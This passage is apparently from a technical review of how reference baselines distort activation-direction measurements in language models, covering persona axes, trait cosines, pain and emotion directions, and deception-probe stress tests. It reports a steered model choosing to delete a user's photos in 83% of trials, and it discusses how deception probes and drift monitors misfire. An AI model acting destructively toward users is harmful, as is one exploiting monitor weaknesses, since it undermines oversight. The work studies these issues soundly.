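Yoo and colleagues found that a fixed threshold set in English fails in other languages. Lu and colleagues had proposed a safety method called activation capping, which raises any projection on the Assistant Axis that falls below a threshold. They set the threshold at roughly the projection of the average default response in English. Yoo and colleagues projected default responses in the 30 other languages onto the English axis, and the average for each one fell below the threshold. Capping would therefore alter the average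 default response in all 30 languages.

Yoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the default is closer to role-play in languages with less text on the web. Another possibility is that each language has its own offset, which lowers the projections of default and role-played responses equally. Subtracting one from the other within a language would cancel that offset. Each language's own axis is such a difference, and it was shorter in languages with less web text (a rank correlation of 0.904). So the default and the roles do seem closer together in those languages, although a language offset could also be lowering the projections onto the English axis.

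### The model's own answer to the same prompt

A researcher can also compare each response with the model's default answer to the same prompt. If $d_i$ is the activation for the default answer to prompt $i$, the score is

$$(h_i - d_i) \cdot u = h_i \cdot u - d_i \cdot u$$

When the amount subtracted varies from prompt to prompt, rankings, correlations and the AUC can all change. Suppose the trait is flattery, and a new system prompt makes the model more flattering. One user shares a poem and another asks about tax.

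| Prompt | New response | Default answer | Score against trait-opposing mean | Score against default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | (100, 4, 1) | (100, 3, 1) | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| Tax question | (100, 2, 1) | (100, 0, 1) | 2.09 | 1.39 |

The reply about the poem scores higher against a fixed reference because it is more flattering. But the model flatters poets even without the new system prompt, and the prompt changed the tax answer more. A fixed reference is therefore better for finding flattering text, while the system prompt's effect is better measured against the model's default answer to each prompt.

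When scores are averaged over a set of prompts, subtracting each prompt's default-answer score gives the same result as subtracting the average default-answer score. The same is true when building a mean difference from pairs. Pairing still makes the average more precise if some prompts raise the scores of both answers, because the subtraction cancels that shared variation.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, compared personas in this way. Three small chat models replied to the same 200 posts from people seeking support. For each persona, they subtracted the result for the neutral instruction "You are a person" on the same posts. They used three directions, for expressing emotion, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions. Personas changed the ratings of the replies substantially, but the three directions together captured only about 3%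 of the squared length of the shift in activations. Three random directions would capture less than 0.1%, so the overlap is small but greater than chance. They measured alignment by uncentered cosine similarity, so some of the change along each direction could come from a change in the length of the activations.

Experiments on self-recognition show how much a varying reference can matter. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries, either as one of these characters or in its default state, and judged whether it had written them. To predict the judgments, G. subtracted the judging character's uncertainty about each next word of a summary from the default model's uncertainty. The default model is the reference here in the same sense as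 it is for a projection, although this measure uses entropy.

G. then tried each of the 22 characters as the reference in place of the default. For seven of the eight judges furthest from the default, a group that includes the pirate, the default was among the three best of the 23 references. For judges resembling the default, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. If each reference had given every summary the same value, all 23 would have produced the same correlation. The rankings differ because the reference models assign low probability to different summaries. They also suggest that default behaviour is not the best reference for every purpose, even within one model.

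Generating a default answer to every prompt takes time, so some researchers use a substitute. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for harmless-looking training examples that would make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. It uses a direction equal to the average activation on compliant answers to harmful prompts minus the average on refusals. For each training example, it projects the response's average activation onto this direction, then subtracts the projection at the prompt's last token, which it uses in place of the projection for the model's own answer.

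The activation at a prompt's last token and the average activation over a response are different kinds of activation, so the difference between them reflects more than a change in compliance. If the extra part is about the same for every example, it shifts all the scores by about the same amount and barely changes their ranking. Zhang and colleagues mainly need the ranking, which they use to decide which examples to filter out. Interpreting the sign of the score would require generating the actual answers.

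Whether the reference is fixed or per-prompt also affects what counts as drift. Lu and colleagues found that conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness moved models away from the default end of the Assistant Axis, while models stayed near it in coding conversations. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply.

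A low score in the tenth turn of a therapy-like conversation could mean that the conversation has gradually changed the model, or that the model always answers such messages that way. Giving the model the same message in a fresh conversation would help separate these explanations. If the fresh answer scores just as low, the earlier turns did not cause the low score. The answer could still be harmful, so the fixed reference might still be useful for safety monitoring.

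### The same model before training

A researcher can measure how training changed a trait by using the model's activations from before training as the reference. A positive score then means that training moved the activations along the trait direction. This may be because the model behaves differently, but training can also change activations on text unrelated to the trait.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in 33 models with extra training on a narrow subject. Some had learned false facts about baking, some gave risky financial advice, and one had been trained to favor cats. They ran each model and its earlier version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

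These differences revealed the subject of the training. The researchers translated them into words and got "cat" and "kitty" for the model that liked cats, and "stocks" and "options" for a financial model. An AI agent with access to this information, and five chances to question the models, identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent that could only talk to the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 chances.

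Narrow training can add a component to a model's activations that is present whatever the model is reading. Suppose a researcher builds a direction for recklessness from examples that include a lot of investment advice. A model trained on risky financial tips may then score higher than its earlier version on a text about gardening, because the direction partly represents finance. The higher score would reflect a real change from training but would overstate how reckless the model is about gardening.

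The component affects behaviour. Adding it to the activations made the models write text resembling their training data. When Minder and colleagues replaced it with the corresponding part of the earlier model's activations, three models became worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests the component is a form of overfitting.

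The problem is less serious for models with broader training. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Safety researchers often study narrowly trained models because the change in behaviour is known in advance, so they are more likely than other researchers to encounter the problem.

The researcher also has to choose which earlier version to use. Minder and colleagues usually compared a fine-tuned chat model with the chat model it came from. For five sets of false facts, they also tried the original pretrained model, before any chat training. The traces were weaker, but the agent identified the subject about equally well. A trait score may be more sensitive to this choice, because comparing with the pretrained model counts all of chat training's effects on politeness, caution and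 format as effects of the latest training.

Even with a suitable earlier version, the total change combines two effects, because the trained model writes different text and also processes the same text differently. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* separates them. Let $a_0(y)$ be the original model's average activation on a reply $y$, let $a_1(y)$ be the trained model's, and let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the replies that the two models write. Then

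$$a_1(y_1) - a_0(y_0) = \underbrace{a_0(y_1) - a_0(y_0)}_{\text{changed text}} + \underbrace{a_1(y_1) - a_0(y_1)}_{\text{changed weights}}$$

The changed-text part uses the original model to read both replies. The changed-weights part has both models read the same reply.

One model was trained on AI-written advice selected to match the approach of human advisers. The change in its text moved its score on the Assistant Axis by only −0.06 standard deviations, while the change in its weights moved it by −0.63. A researcher could report that this model had stayed close to its default persona or that it had moved away, depending on which model processed the replies.

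Reading every reply with the original model is safer for claims about behaviour, because all the replies are then measured along the same direction from the same zero. Measured this way, a model trained to directly imitate human advice scored 2.4 standard deviations higher on impoliteness and 2.1 higher on apathy. The impoliteness direction also separated contemptuous replies from the rest with an AUC of 0.98, so the change in impoliteness is probably real. But this method misses any change inside the trained model that doesn't appear in its text. The changed-weights part might detect such a change, but it also includes any shift in how the trained model represents the same content.

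There is some evidence that directions survive training. Lu and colleagues had the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B read the chat version's role-play responses, then compared activations in the two versions. After they subtracted the average role, the top three principal components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The average activations for every role had a cosine similarity above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence because those averages still include the common offset, which probably accounts for much of the similarity.

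*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that trait directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. The real directions had 3 to 10 times as much effect as random directions or directions built from shuffled labels. But the zero point of a direction's scores can shift even if the direction still works for steering. If training shifts every activation by the same vector, adding the direction can still push the model towards the trait, but every score changes by the projection of that shift onto the direction.

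## How a shared baseline changes the apparent relation between traits

To test whether a model represents two traits separately, such as pain and fear, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between the traits' directions. A value near 1 suggests that both directions represent the same trait, and a value near 0 suggests that the traits are unrelated.

*PERSONA* reports cosines of 0.751 between calm and dependable and 0.635 between outgoing and careless, and attributes them to stereotypes in the training text. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) treats two personality directions as strongly overlapping if their cosine is above 0.5, and makes them orthogonal. It leaves weaker overlaps alone because making all the directions orthogonal greatly weakened steering.

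If a researcher subtracts the same baseline to build both directions, the cosine between them depends on that baseline as well as on the two traits. Both uses of the cosine assume that it depends only on the traits.

### Two unrelated traits with one baseline

Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations for two traits, and let $b$ be the baseline that the researcher subtracts from both. Suppose that all three, measured from the common offset, are at right angles to one another and have the same length $L$. The dot product of the two directions is then

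$$(\mu_A - b)\cdot(\mu_B - b) = \mu_A\cdot\mu_B - \mu_A\cdot b - b\cdot\mu_B + b\cdot b = L^2$$

because the first three terms are zero. Each direction has length $\sqrt{2}\,L$, so the cosine is $L^2 / 2L^2 = 0.5$. The two traits have nothing in common, but both directions contain $-b$. Such a pair would be right at the threshold that *Activation-Space Personality Steering* uses for strong overlap.

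The three averages form a triangle, and the cosine measures the angle at the baseline's corner. Here the triangle is equilateral, so the angle is 60 degrees. Moving the baseline further from the trait averages narrows the angle and raises the cosine. The cosine is 0.8 if the baseline is twice as long as the trait averages, and 0.2 if it is half as long.

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, coding tasks that no program can satisfy. After the first attempt, the user sent one of eight kinds of follow-up message, with 20 conversations for each kind. Usman built a direction for each kind by subtracting the average activation after the calm message. The directions for urgency (the system is down) and approval (senior leaders are watching) had a cosine of 0.957, and Usman describes them as nearly identical.

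Usman also warns that the calm message is not neutral. It includes a request for the model's "most truthful, general, constraint-aware answer", so the directions for urgency and approval both partly reflect the absence of that request.

The published figures allow a check that does not depend on the baseline, because the distance between two averages stays the same wherever the third corner is. If $p$ and $q$ are the distances of two averages from the baseline, their distance $d$ from each other is given by

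$$d^2 = p^2 + q^2 - 2pq\cos$$

The averages for urgency, approval and curiosity are 41.0, 39.2 and 34.8 from the average for calm. The cosine between urgency and curiosity is −0.252. Urgency is therefore about 12 from approval and about 60 from curiosity. Approval is closer to urgency than curiosity is, whichever baseline is used. Whether 12 is small enough to call urgency and approval identical depends on how much the averages vary by chance with 20 conversations each.

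The baseline can also be a model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared directions for 24 traits, each measured as the change fine-tuning made to the same base model. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, largely because the fine-tuned models had drifted in a common direction regardless of the trait. Their behavioural tests on newer models also showed drift. The average side effect of training on other traits predicted the side effects of training on a given trait, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

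Hunter and colleagues also trained copies of the newer models on data designed to elicit no trait in particular. Using copies like these as the baseline, instead of the untrained model, should cancel some of the drift, but probably not all of it, since the changes in the copies had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with the drift.

Another solution is to contrast each trait with its own opposite. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, did this in Qwen 2.5-7B for 385 scales, such as joyful to miserable. The mean cosine between the directions was 0.003. This average means little, because the order of the poles is a convention and reversing a scale flips the sign of all its cosines. The pattern of cosines across pairs of scales is more informative, and it had a correlation of 0.77 with the pattern in human ratings of fictional characters.

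*PERSONA* also gives each trait its own suppressing prompt, so a common baseline can't explain why calm and dependable overlap. The two contrasts may still share something other than the traits, such as a more measured style in the calm and dependable answers.

### Subtracting the average over all the concepts

Subtracting the average over all the concepts, as Anthropic did with its 171 emotions, has the opposite effect on the cosines. Let $v_k$ be the average for concept $k$ minus the average over all $K$ concepts. These vectors sum to zero, so

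$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k v_k \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lVert v_k\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\cdot v_j$$

If every vector has length $L$, the first sum is $KL^2$. The second has $K(K-1)$ terms, which average $L^2$ times the mean cosine $\bar c$. Therefore

$$KL^2 + K(K-1)L^2\,\bar c = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The mean cosine is −1 for two concepts, −0.5 for three, −0.09 for twelve and −0.006 for 171. No set of $K$ vectors can have a lower mean cosine, since the squared length of a sum can't be negative. If the lengths differ, the mean cosine can be higher.

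A made-up example with three emotions shows how much results can differ between the two kinds of baseline. Its coordinates are general emotionality, fear, joy and anger, and neutral text is at zero on all four.

| Emotion | Average activation | Minus neutral text | Minus average of the three emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | (5, 3, 0, 0) | (5, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −1, −1) |
| Joy | (5, 0, 3, 0) | (5, 0, 3, 0) | (0, −1, 2, −1) |
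| Anger | (5, 0, 0, 3) | (5, 0, 0, 3) | (0, −1, −1, 2) |

The cosine between any two emotions is 0.74 when the baseline is neutral text and −0.5 when it is the average emotion. A researcher might conclude from the first result that the model's representations of fear and joy barely differ, and from the second that they are partial opposites.

Brain researchers have the same problem when they compare patterns of activity. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated responses to faces and houses that had a correlation of 0.3. Subtracting the mean of the two patterns changed the correlation to −1, as it always does with two conditions. The simulated response to faces was also much more consistent between two sets of scans than the response to houses, but after the subtraction the two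 looked equally consistent.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that negative correlations produced in this way are not evidence of opposing brain activity, and they recommend skipping the subtraction in most cases. That advice is hard to follow with language models because the common offset can push uncentered cosines above 0.9. They also conclude that the subtraction does not affect whether a researcher can tell the conditions apart, and this applies more directly to language models.

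### Scores that always sum to zero

Vectors that sum to zero also constrain the scores. For any activation $h$ and reference mean $m$,

$$\sum_k (h - m)\cdot v_k = (h - m)\cdot \sum_k v_k = 0$$

so the scores cannot all be high at once. In the example, a text at (5, 3, 3, 3), as fearful, joyful and angry as the average text for each emotion, scores 0 on all three emotions. So does neutral text.

Scaling each direction to length one does not remove the constraint. The scores then sum to zero when weighted by the vectors' original lengths, and since those weights are all positive, the scores still can't all be positive. Removing neutral-text components doesn't remove it either, because the cleaned vectors also sum to zero.

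Psychologists call scores like these ipsative. They come from forced-choice questionnaires, which ask people to rank statements instead of rating each one. *A Deep Learning-Based Latent Trait Model for Forced-Choice Personality Assessment* explains that the traditional method gives one point for the statement that describes a person best and subtracts one for the statement that describes them worst. Every person's total is then zero, so nobody can score high on everything.

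Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) write in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* that this makes comparisons between people impossible. If one person scores higher than another on sociability, the first person may be more sociable or may just be lower on the other traits. In their simulations, traditional scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits, so measuring many emotions may not solve the problem for activations.

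*The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* gives the same formula, −1/(k−1), for the average correlation among k ipsative scales. It adds that their covariances with any outside measure sum to zero. This also holds for unscaled emotion scores, so if desperation correlates positively with how often a model misbehaves, at least one other emotion must correlate negatively. A finding that calm "protects" against misbehaviour could partly result from this arithmetic.

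A forced-choice questionnaire never records the person's overall level, but a language model's activations contain it. The researcher can recover the overall level by adding one more direction, from neutral text to the average emotional text. The text with all three emotions scores far above neutral text along that direction.

### The Pain Axis study under three baselines

The choice of baseline had a large effect in a study of whether language models represent pain separately from other unpleasant states. For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 200 sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological (such as grief), social (such as humiliation), moral injury (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as repeated failure). The other five are controls: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad states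 of the world, painless bodily sensation and neutral statements such as "The train enters the station." Most of the controls share one property with pain.

This dataset has two versions. S1 uses a fixed template and changes only one or two key words between categories, so sentence length and verbs match. S2 uses freer, more natural language. Both have first-person and third-person variants. The researchers added "I feel:" to every sentence and, for the main analyses, read the activation at the final token.

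The pain direction is the average over the five pain categories minus the average over the five controls. Tagliabue and colleagues then removed the principal components that explained half the variance in the control sentences. They repeated this in 25 open models, 11 base and 14 instruction-tuned, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. On held-out sentences, the AUC for distinguishing pain sentences from controls was 0.91 to 1.00 with S2 and 0.85 to 0.94 with S1.

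For fear, negative emotion and the other comparison directions, they subtracted only the neutral sentences. The original recipe therefore compares a pain direction computed against one baseline with a fear direction computed against another. Later versions of the paper add two constructions that use the same baseline for every direction. The table gives cosines averaged over 23 of the models, except for the original figures for S2 with fear and negative emotion, which cover all 25.

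| Baseline | Pain (S2) and fear | Pain (S2) and negative emotion | Pain (S1) and pain (S2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Neutral sentences for all | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Pooled controls for all | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The pooled controls contain the fear and negative-emotion sentences, so subtracting them removes much of what pain shares with those states. A simple model shows how large this effect can be. In the model, neutral sentences are at zero. Pain, fear, negative emotion and bad world states share an aversive component of length 1, and each also has its own component of length 1. Bodily sensation has only its own component, also of length 1. All the components are orthogonal.

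Three of the five controls are aversive, so the pooled average contains 0.6 of the aversive component and 0.2 of each control's own component. Subtracting this average from pain leaves 0.4 of the aversive component, all of pain's own component and −0.2 of fear's own component. The dot product with the fear direction is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the cosine is 0.12. The next table gives the cosine of pain with fear for all three baselines. The last column is for the case where pain has no component of its own.

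| Baseline | Model with a pain component | Model without a pain component |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Neutral sentences for all | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Pooled controls for all | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first column is close to the measured cosines of 0.12, 0.58 and 0.08. The match is partly luck, since the model assumes equal lengths and leaves out the removal of principal components, but it shows that one set of activations can produce all three results. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found a similar pattern in static word embeddings, so the pattern doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

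Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion, as any aversive state would, and also has a smaller, distinct component. The evidence for the shared component is fairly good, although a common baseline can produce a cosine of 0.5 by itself. Measuring the cosine between pain and painless bodily sensation, with neutral sentences as the baseline for both, would help show how much of the 0.58 and 0.77 cosines comes from aversiveness.

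The low cosines are weaker evidence for a distinct pain component than they appear, because the original recipe gives a cosine of only 0.25 even in the model without any pain component. When every direction used neutral sentences as its baseline, pain was also closer to negative emotion (0.77) than fear was (0.66). The directions in each of the two apparent clusters in the original cosines, one for pain and one for negative states, also shared a type of baseline.

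The words that the S2 direction promotes in the models' output vocabulary are better evidence. They include "hurt", "worthless" and the Dutch, French and German words for pain, which a purely general aversive direction would be less likely to promote.

The largest remaining overlap was with sadness, at 0.38 under the original recipe. Tagliabue and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between sadness and psychological suffering, which is plausible, but sadness was also not among the five controls, so the recipe never subtracted it. In the simple model, leaving an aversive state out of the controls raises its cosine with pain from 0.12 to 0.25.

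### Shared speakers in a speech model

Two directions can also overlap because they come from the same sources. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) ran recordings of ten speakers through Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, and built directions for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise. The common baseline was the same speakers' neutral recordings.

Kuli then built each direction from five of the speakers and compared it with directions from the other five. The cosines between different emotions fell by about a third, which Kuli attributes to speaker identity. Some of the fall may also come from the two halves having different neutral recordings and from averaging over fewer speakers.

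The remaining similarity between emotions can also be compared with the similarity between the two halves' estimates of the same emotion. Anger from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with anger from the other half and 0.60 with surprise. Happiness had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. A cosine of 0.60 between two emotions is therefore high here, because it is close to the cosine between two estimates of the same emotion. Sadness was clearly separate, with a cosine to itself 0.58 higher than to any other emotion.

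These similarities matched the steering results. When Kuli steered the model towards anger or surprise, a classifier of emotional speech rated the output as more happy than angry or surprised. Steering towards sadness worked as intended.

Kuli also tried removing the direction that the emotions shared, which changed the cosine between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56. Anger, happiness and surprise all lay close to the shared direction, so removing it was much like subtracting their average, which gives a mean pairwise cosine of −0.5 if the resulting vectors have equal lengths. The negative cosine is therefore not evidence that anger and happiness are opposites.

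Removing half of the shared component improved steering towards anger, raising the classifier's average probability of anger from 0.18 to 0.29. Removing all of it lowered the probability to 0.02. The shared component therefore included something necessary for the model to sound angry.

### Comparisons that do not depend on the baseline

The most direct test of whether two traits are distinct is to subtract one from the other, which cancels any baseline they share. To compare pain with fear, a researcher can build a pain-minus-fear direction from some of the sentences and compute its AUC on the rest. The held-out sentences should differ from the others in topic and source, because otherwise a high AUC may reflect those differences rather than the difference between pain and fear.

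The choice of baseline also does not affect a classifier trained on the activations if the classifier includes a fitted constant. Kuli's classifier distinguished anger, happiness and surprise in speakers it had not heard during training, with 68% accuracy at layer 24, compared with 33% for guessing. Moshi's activations therefore differ between these emotions, even though the emotion-minus-neutral directions are nearly the same.

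Passing these tests shows only that the activations differ. Fear of dogs and fear of heights would probably pass too, but few people would call them separate emotions. A stronger claim requires evidence that the two states respond to different causes or have different effects.

Tagliabue and colleagues scored 420 conversations and standardised the scores within each model. On the pain directions, conversations in which a user mistreated the model averaged 0.43, and those in which the user was suffering averaged −0.60. The order was reversed for fear, with averages of 0.16 for mistreatment and 0.38 for user suffering. Changing the reference mean would not affect these gaps.

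Subtracting controls that include fear and negative emotion can give the pain direction a negative weight on whatever is specific to those two traits. Conversations about a suffering user scored high on both, so their low pain scores may partly reflect the subtraction, and a different contrast set could change those scores.

The effects of steering also differed. Tagliabue and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to choose between a button that deletes the user's photos and one that turns on a lamp. It chose deletion in 83% of trials with the pain direction added, 10% with sadness, 7% with fear and none without steering. The directions also have different baselines, however. Repeating both experiments with neutral sentences as the baseline for every direction would show whether the differences come from the states or from the baselines.

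## Telling a disposition from a dataset artifact

Suppose a model writes an accurate summary of a fraud trial and gets a high deception score. The score could come from the topic of fraud, the description of a person who deceived others, or words associated with lying that the summary probably contains, such as "fake" and "concealed". It could also come from the model's own tendency to deceive, but an accurate summary is no evidence of that tendency.

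All four can enter through the examples that define the direction or through the text that the researcher scores.

| What the score reflects | In the examples that define the direction | In the text that the researcher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Deceptive examples contain more denials than honest ones | An honest reply contains many denials |
| Topic | More of the deceptive examples are about money | A user asks about a tax return |
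| A character's trait | The examples are stories about liars | A user asks for a story with a liar in it |
| The model's own tendency | The examples are lies that the model told unprompted | The model lies to a user |

An artifact changes a score only if the direction has some weight on it and the new text differs from the reference mean in that respect. In the running example, both conditions held for style, which added 1.39 to the default responses' score. A researcher can therefore balance the examples in style or compare only texts that match in style.

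Most trait directions are computed from examples of a character showing the trait. Even when the model writes the examples itself, it has been instructed to be flattering or cruel. Using the direction to measure the model's disposition assumes that the same direction is active when the model flatters someone without being instructed to.

In its study of emotion concepts, Anthropic reports that emotion vectors become active when a text expresses an emotion, when it mentions someone known to feel it, and when a situation would probably provoke it in the character the model is playing. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at the current token and do not persistently track the state of any one person or character, including the assistant. The model can still keep track of a character's state by attending to earlier tokens, but a single reading isn't enough to tell whose emotion it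 reflects.

In one test, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 twelve messages from users, such as one from a person whose apartment a burglar was trying to enter, and measured activations just before the reply. The expected emotions rose, but "loving" was active for all twelve messages. Anthropic considers this consistent with a tendency to reply with empathy. If so, the readings mix the user's emotion with the tone of the coming answer. The constant "loving" activation could also result from where zero was set, since Hollowell found that some emotion vectors in Gemma scored high on every scenario until each vector's average was subtracted.

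### What static word embeddings can reproduce

Repeating the analysis without a language model can show how much of a result comes from words alone. Static word embeddings suit this because a word has the same vector in every sentence, based only on which other words tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each text, which ignores word order, so "the dog frightened the man" and "the man frightened the dog" have the same average.

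An average of word vectors has no disposition, so if it passes a test, passing that test can't be evidence that a language model has a disposition.

Barenholtz applied the method from *The Pain Axis* to three static word embeddings: GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. The table gives the AUC for separating held-out pain sentences from the controls. An independent review had already tried keyword counts and concluded from their modest results that the separation in the language models was not lexical.

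| Sentences | Keyword counts | Static embeddings | 25 language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freer wording (S2) | 0.73 | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Fixed template (S1) | 0.67 | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

The review was right about keywords, but words can carry information about pain without naming it. The embeddings close about half the gap between keyword counts and the language models.

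The word averages also pass a test that seems to require understanding negation. *The Pain Axis* includes descriptions of explicitly painless injuries, and the language models score these well below painful ones. The word averages do too, presumably because words like "numb" shift the average.

Barenholtz examined Anthropic's ban on using the emotion word or its synonyms in its emotion stories. The ban leaves the surrounding vocabulary in place. Anthropic's sample story for "desperate" is about a man who has lost his job, whose wife has left him and who faces arrest, and many of the story's words often appear near "desperate" in other texts.

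Barenholtz used 709 stories that Qwen 2.5-7B wrote about 12 emotions from Anthropic's prompt. On topics not used to build the directions, the embeddings separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They assigned 41% to 51% of the stories to the right emotion, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one.

Barenholtz then built directions without stories, by taking the vector for an emotion word such as "afraid" and subtracting the average vector of the other eleven. These directions reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80, so the static vector for a word that the stories never use already contains much of the signal in the stories.

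The ban could have made the stories unusual, so Barenholtz repeated the test on the GoEmotions comments, which cover 27 emotions, and got an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of the total, lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

The embeddings fail some tests. Their S2 pain direction only weakly separates pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), and their S1 direction barely separates pain from these or from everyday statements (0.44 to 0.60). The language models' directions separate pain from both in every model. The models' pain direction also overlaps more with sadness (a cosine of 0.38, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for the embeddings), but this is hardly evidence that the models represent pain more specifically.

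Matching a static word embedding does not show that a language model relies on the same word associations. The model may represent both the words and something more abstract that goes with them. Barenholtz tested this for another kind of information, the locations of about 40,000 places. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations explained 88% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Barenholtz then predicted the activations from the static embedding, removed the predicted part, and retrained the probe, which explained only 27% to 39%.

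Two comparisons support the result. The probe did almost as well as before when Barenholtz assigned the static vectors to the wrong places before the prediction, or removed random directions with the same share of variance. The probe had therefore mostly used information that the static vectors also contain. Repeating this test on emotion and pain directions would be more informative than comparing AUCs, because it examines the activations themselves.

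Word averages are also a weak model of word associations. A model that took phrases into account would probably close more of the gap, so the baseline gives a minimum for what word associations can do. Barenholtz concludes that researchers should report how far a language model exceeds the baseline and what kind of information makes up the excess.

### The reply from the Pain Axis study

Tagliabue and colleagues responded in October 2026 with a third version of their paper. They applied their recipe to four embeddings and confirmed that these separate pain from the controls, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. They argue that this separation only requires distinguishing the meanings of two sets of sentences, and that the embeddings do not reproduce the pain direction's other properties.

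| Property | 25 language models | Four static embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the S1 and S2 pain directions | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Score for harm to the model minus score for user suffering | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |
| Average score of first-person pain sentences | 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Average score of third-person pain sentences | −0.07 | 0.29 to 1.15 |

The scores are in standard deviations. The second row comes from the study's 420 conversations, some of which are neutral.

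The last two rows are especially useful because changing "I" to "she" keeps most of the words the same. The language models' average falls almost to zero, but the averages for three of the four embeddings barely fall or even rise. Averages of word vectors are therefore not enough to explain the drop in the language models.

The conversations about mistreatment address the model as "you", while those about suffering are about the user, so this result doesn't show that the models represent harm to themselves. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore wrote 60 kind messages to the model, with praise, compassion and validation. They also rewrote 60 hostile messages so that the user aims the same words at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot".

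Their averages on the pain direction fit in a small table. The hostile messages are insults, denials that the model is a person, and rude criticism.

| | About the model | Not about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Other messages | −0.03 (kind) | −0.35 (neutral), −0.60 (user suffering) |

Tagliabue and colleagues conclude from the top row that wording alone can't explain the scores. The redirected insults reuse most of the words, yet the score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of message. The scores for fear and negative emotion fell much less. The researchers also conclude that grammatical person can't explain the scores, because kind messages scored well below hostile ones.

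Both conclusions are right, but the two effects together could explain most of the pattern. Making a message about the model raises the score by 0.46 if the message is hostile. If it is not hostile, the rise is 0.32 or 0.57, depending on which comparison is used. A direction for harm to the model should show a larger rise for hostile messages than for kind ones, and there is no clear sign of that. (The comparison is rough because the redirected insults were scored against a slightly revised set of conversations.)

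Tagliabue and colleagues also examined whose state the direction represents. They swapped the user's and assistant's lines and measured activations where the user was about to reply. The gap between harm and suffering hardly changed, from 1.07 before the swap to 0.98 after it. The gap also remained when a line at the start of the conversation gave the model another identity, such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot.

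When the messages were presented as lines between two characters in a book, the unstandardised gap in the typical model shrank to 22% of its original size, while the overall spread of scores shrank only to about half. Tagliabue and colleagues find the results consistent with a direction that follows whoever is about to reply, but they don't consider this established because the models may not have fully adopted the identities.

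Barenholtz's challenge therefore holds against the AUCs, but the reply shows that word averages don't explain everything. The language models seem to add information about who is speaking to whom. This information depends on context, but it still describes the conversation, and a model could represent it accurately whatever its own dispositions are.

### Stress tests of deception probes

Researchers can also test a direction on texts that resemble examples of the trait but lack it. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) did this with two deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One probe was trained on factual statements that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on short scenes in which a character has a reason to lie.

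Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that lead the model to say false things without trying to mislead anyone. In one, the model plays a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In another, it plays an actor reciting a student's excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Every response counts as honest, so any that is flagged as deceptive is a false positive.

| Task | False alarms |
|---|---|
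| Sarcasm, wrong-answers game, counterfactual statements, recital | 87% to 100% |
| Alien visitor to Earth, paraphrase, translation | below 36% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% for the instruction probe, 96% for the scene probe |

The probes evidently respond to something other than an intention to deceive, such as falsehood or the framing of a scene. But not all of the lower rates show that the probes work. The alien task, for instance, may contain fewer falsehoods, since in the paper's example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

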